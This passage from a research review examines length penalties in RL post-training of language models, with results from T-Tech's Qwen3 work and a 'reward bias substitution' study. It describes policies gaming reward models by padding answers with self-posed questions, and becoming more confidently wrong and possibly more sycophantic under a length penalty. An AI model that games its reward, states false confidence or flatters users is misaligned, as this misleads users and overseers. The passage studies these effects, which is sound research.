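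An external model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored these benchmarks, so the lower average does not depend on the self-judge's scores. The result is the clearest evidence that a length penalty can protect quality when a model grades itself. But the judge stayed frozen and had access to a document that the solver did not, so it had better information than the judge in an ordinary self-rewarding loop.

### A penalty in a production model

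*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov et al., 2026) describes how T-Tech built a model that serves more than 200 of its internal applications. The team tested their approach to length on Qwen3 8B before using it on the 32-billion-parameter version. A separate reward model scored the answers and favored long ones. When they used GRPO without a length penalty, the policy learned to ask itself extra questions and answer them.

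Their penalty multiplies each answer's reward by a factor based on how its length compares with that of a larger model's answer to the same prompt. Reward-model scores can be negative, and halving a score of −4 would raise it to −2, rewarding a bad answer for being long. Their formula therefore reverses the adjustment for negative scores. They also made the KL penalty ten times stronger.

| Qwen3 8B | Score on Russian Arena-Hard | Length (tokens) | Score on company requests | Length (tokens) |
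|---|---|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | 74.92 | 1,388 | 54.81 | 308 |
| DPO | 85.13 | 2,064 | 57.44 | 384 |
| DPO with more short chosen answers | 85.56 | 2,010 | 57.05 | 375 |
| GRPO with length penalty | 82.66 | 1,274 | 59.09 | 362 |
| GRPO with length penalty and stronger KL penalty | 86.02 | 1,220 | 58.31 | 320 |

Tsymboi and colleagues' final recipe matched DPO's scores with 41% fewer tokens on Arena-Hard. Until they strengthened the KL penalty, the model trained with the length penalty scored lower and got worse at tasks outside general chat, such as those their other specialized models handled. Adding more short chosen answers to the DPO data hardly changed length.

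### Shorter answers, more confidence and less accuracy

In the studies so far, the evidence that quality held comes mostly from judge scores and a few standard benchmarks. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, looked for changes that such tests might miss. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using Skywork-Reward-V2 and a subtractive penalty:

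$$
\hat R = R - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100}
$$

They trained the model four times at each of three penalty strengths, $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8. Besides length, they measured accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple choice, and on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answers to factual questions. They also recorded how confident the model said it was, and whether that confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

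| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Confidence AUROC | 0.72 | 0.65 |

AUROC is the probability that the model states higher confidence for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 is chance level. The penalized model was therefore wrong more often and more confident on average, and its stated confidence was a worse guide to which answers were right. Someone who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

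Training without the penalty left confidence, AUROC and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, where correcting one bias leads the policy to exploit another. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and that reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher.

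The experiment supports the first half of this account better than the second. Accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4, and the results do not show that the rise in confidence caused the loss of accuracy. The policy may also have stopped writing out facts that had helped it reach the right answer. With $\lambda = 8$, cutting 34 tokens earns 2.7 points of reward regardless of the answer's content, which is the weakness Li and colleagues found in subtractive penalties. Their multiplicative penalty used the same reward model, but they did not report stated confidence, so it is unclear whether that penalty would have avoided the problem.

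Length is tied to sycophancy as well as confidence. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favor sycophantic responses, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

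### Why a fixed set of answers cannot reveal the change

Developers often test a correction by checking, on a fixed collection of answers, whether the corrected reward still depends on length and still ranks better answers higher. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can show whether a correction has removed a bias, shifted the policy toward another bias, or overcorrected. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the collection.

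The reason is that training acts on the answers the policy itself writes. Their proof constructs four starting policies that give identical results on the fixed test but end up in four different places after training with the same corrected reward. A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward gives a credit of $g$ for each standard deviation of length, a correction removes the credit, and all features of the answers follow a normal distribution. If $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, the correction changes the trained policy's average on any other feature $f$ by

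$$
\Delta f = -\frac{g}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(\ell, f)
$$

The covariance measures how length and the feature vary together in the starting policy's answers. With $g = 0.3$, $\beta = 1$ and a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence, confidence rises by 0.15 standard deviations. If the two are unrelated, it stays the same. The same formula applies to quality, which gives four outcomes:

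| In the starting policy's answers | Length is unrelated to confidence | Longer answers are less confident |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers are worse | Quality rises, confidence stays the same | Quality and confidence both rise |
| Longer answers are better | Quality falls, confidence stays the same | Quality falls, confidence rises |

Only the top left cell is a clean success. The fixed test gives the same result in all four cases because its answers and scores don't depend on what the starting policy writes.

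The problem also affects published corrections. Lamparth and colleagues retested a calibration method that estimates one relationship between length and reward across all prompts. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward for five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newest models now tended to give shorter answers higher rewards, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the one before calibration. When the corrected models were used to pick the best of several answers, the length-controlled win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others.

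### Testing the trained policy on several features

The remedy is to train one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, then compare them. The comparison can distinguish the four outcomes if it measures true quality and every feature that might shift, because those quantities define the outcomes.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward with a short training run, or by using it to pick the best of several answers. They would measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, and repeat the test with two starting models from different families. They also recommend reporting the overall scale of the reward before and after correction. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but has the same effect as halving the KL penalty, so it can change what the policy learns.

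None of the 30 studies they surveyed reported enough to establish a clean success. Twelve showed that the trained policy had improved but did not report what else had changed, and none measured the trained policy's confidence. Even the recommended test covers only the features someone thought to measure. It also needs a measure of true quality. TriviaQA provides one for facts, but such a measure is much harder to get for advice or stories.

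### When the judge is the policy

Lamparth and colleagues' GRPO experiment used a fixed, external reward model. In a self-rewarding loop, the writer and the judge share the same weights, which could make a shift toward confident errors harder to catch. A model that assigns high probability to a false statement when writing will probably often accept it when grading. If a length penalty then removes the hedging, the judge may have no reason left to lower the score. He and colleagues' math experiments are consistent with this, since rewarding a model's confidence usually strengthened whichever answer it already preferred, right or wrong.

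The loop also changes both sides of the formula above. Each round starts from a new policy, in which length may relate differently to confidence and quality, and the amount of credit a self-judge gives for length can change too. A penalty that passes every test after one round could therefore cause a shift two rounds later. DICE recalculates its penalty in each round, but only to balance length. In *SCOPE*, a run without a penalty looked normal for two rounds before a problem appeared.

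A length penalty on answers might also affect grading. Training for brevity could shorten the judge's written justifications, which might make its judgments less accurate, since Jayarao and colleagues found that a model judged more accurately when it reasoned first. In *Meta-Rewarding*, Wu and colleagues worried about the opposite effect, that a preference for longer judgments might have made the answers wordier. Logging the length of the judgments would show whether either effect occurs.

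In *SCOPE*, Qwen3 8B's TriviaQA score rose from 77.2 to 80.9 during training with a length penalty, whereas the score fell in Lamparth and colleagues' study. However, the solver could search Wikipedia, and Kwan and colleagues do not report this score for the run without a penalty. Their penalty also applies only to answers longer than 1,024 tokens, while the one that damaged Llama 3.2 3B applied to every token of answers that averaged about 200. Starting a penalty only at lengths where padding is likely may protect short factual answers, but neither study compared the two designs.

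A direct test would train the same model in four ways, with or without a length penalty, and with either its own judgments or an external reward model. After every round, researchers would check factual accuracy against known answers and measure stated confidence and sycophancy. If the penalty reduced accuracy more under self-judging than under the external reward model, the likely reason would be that the writer and judge share weights.
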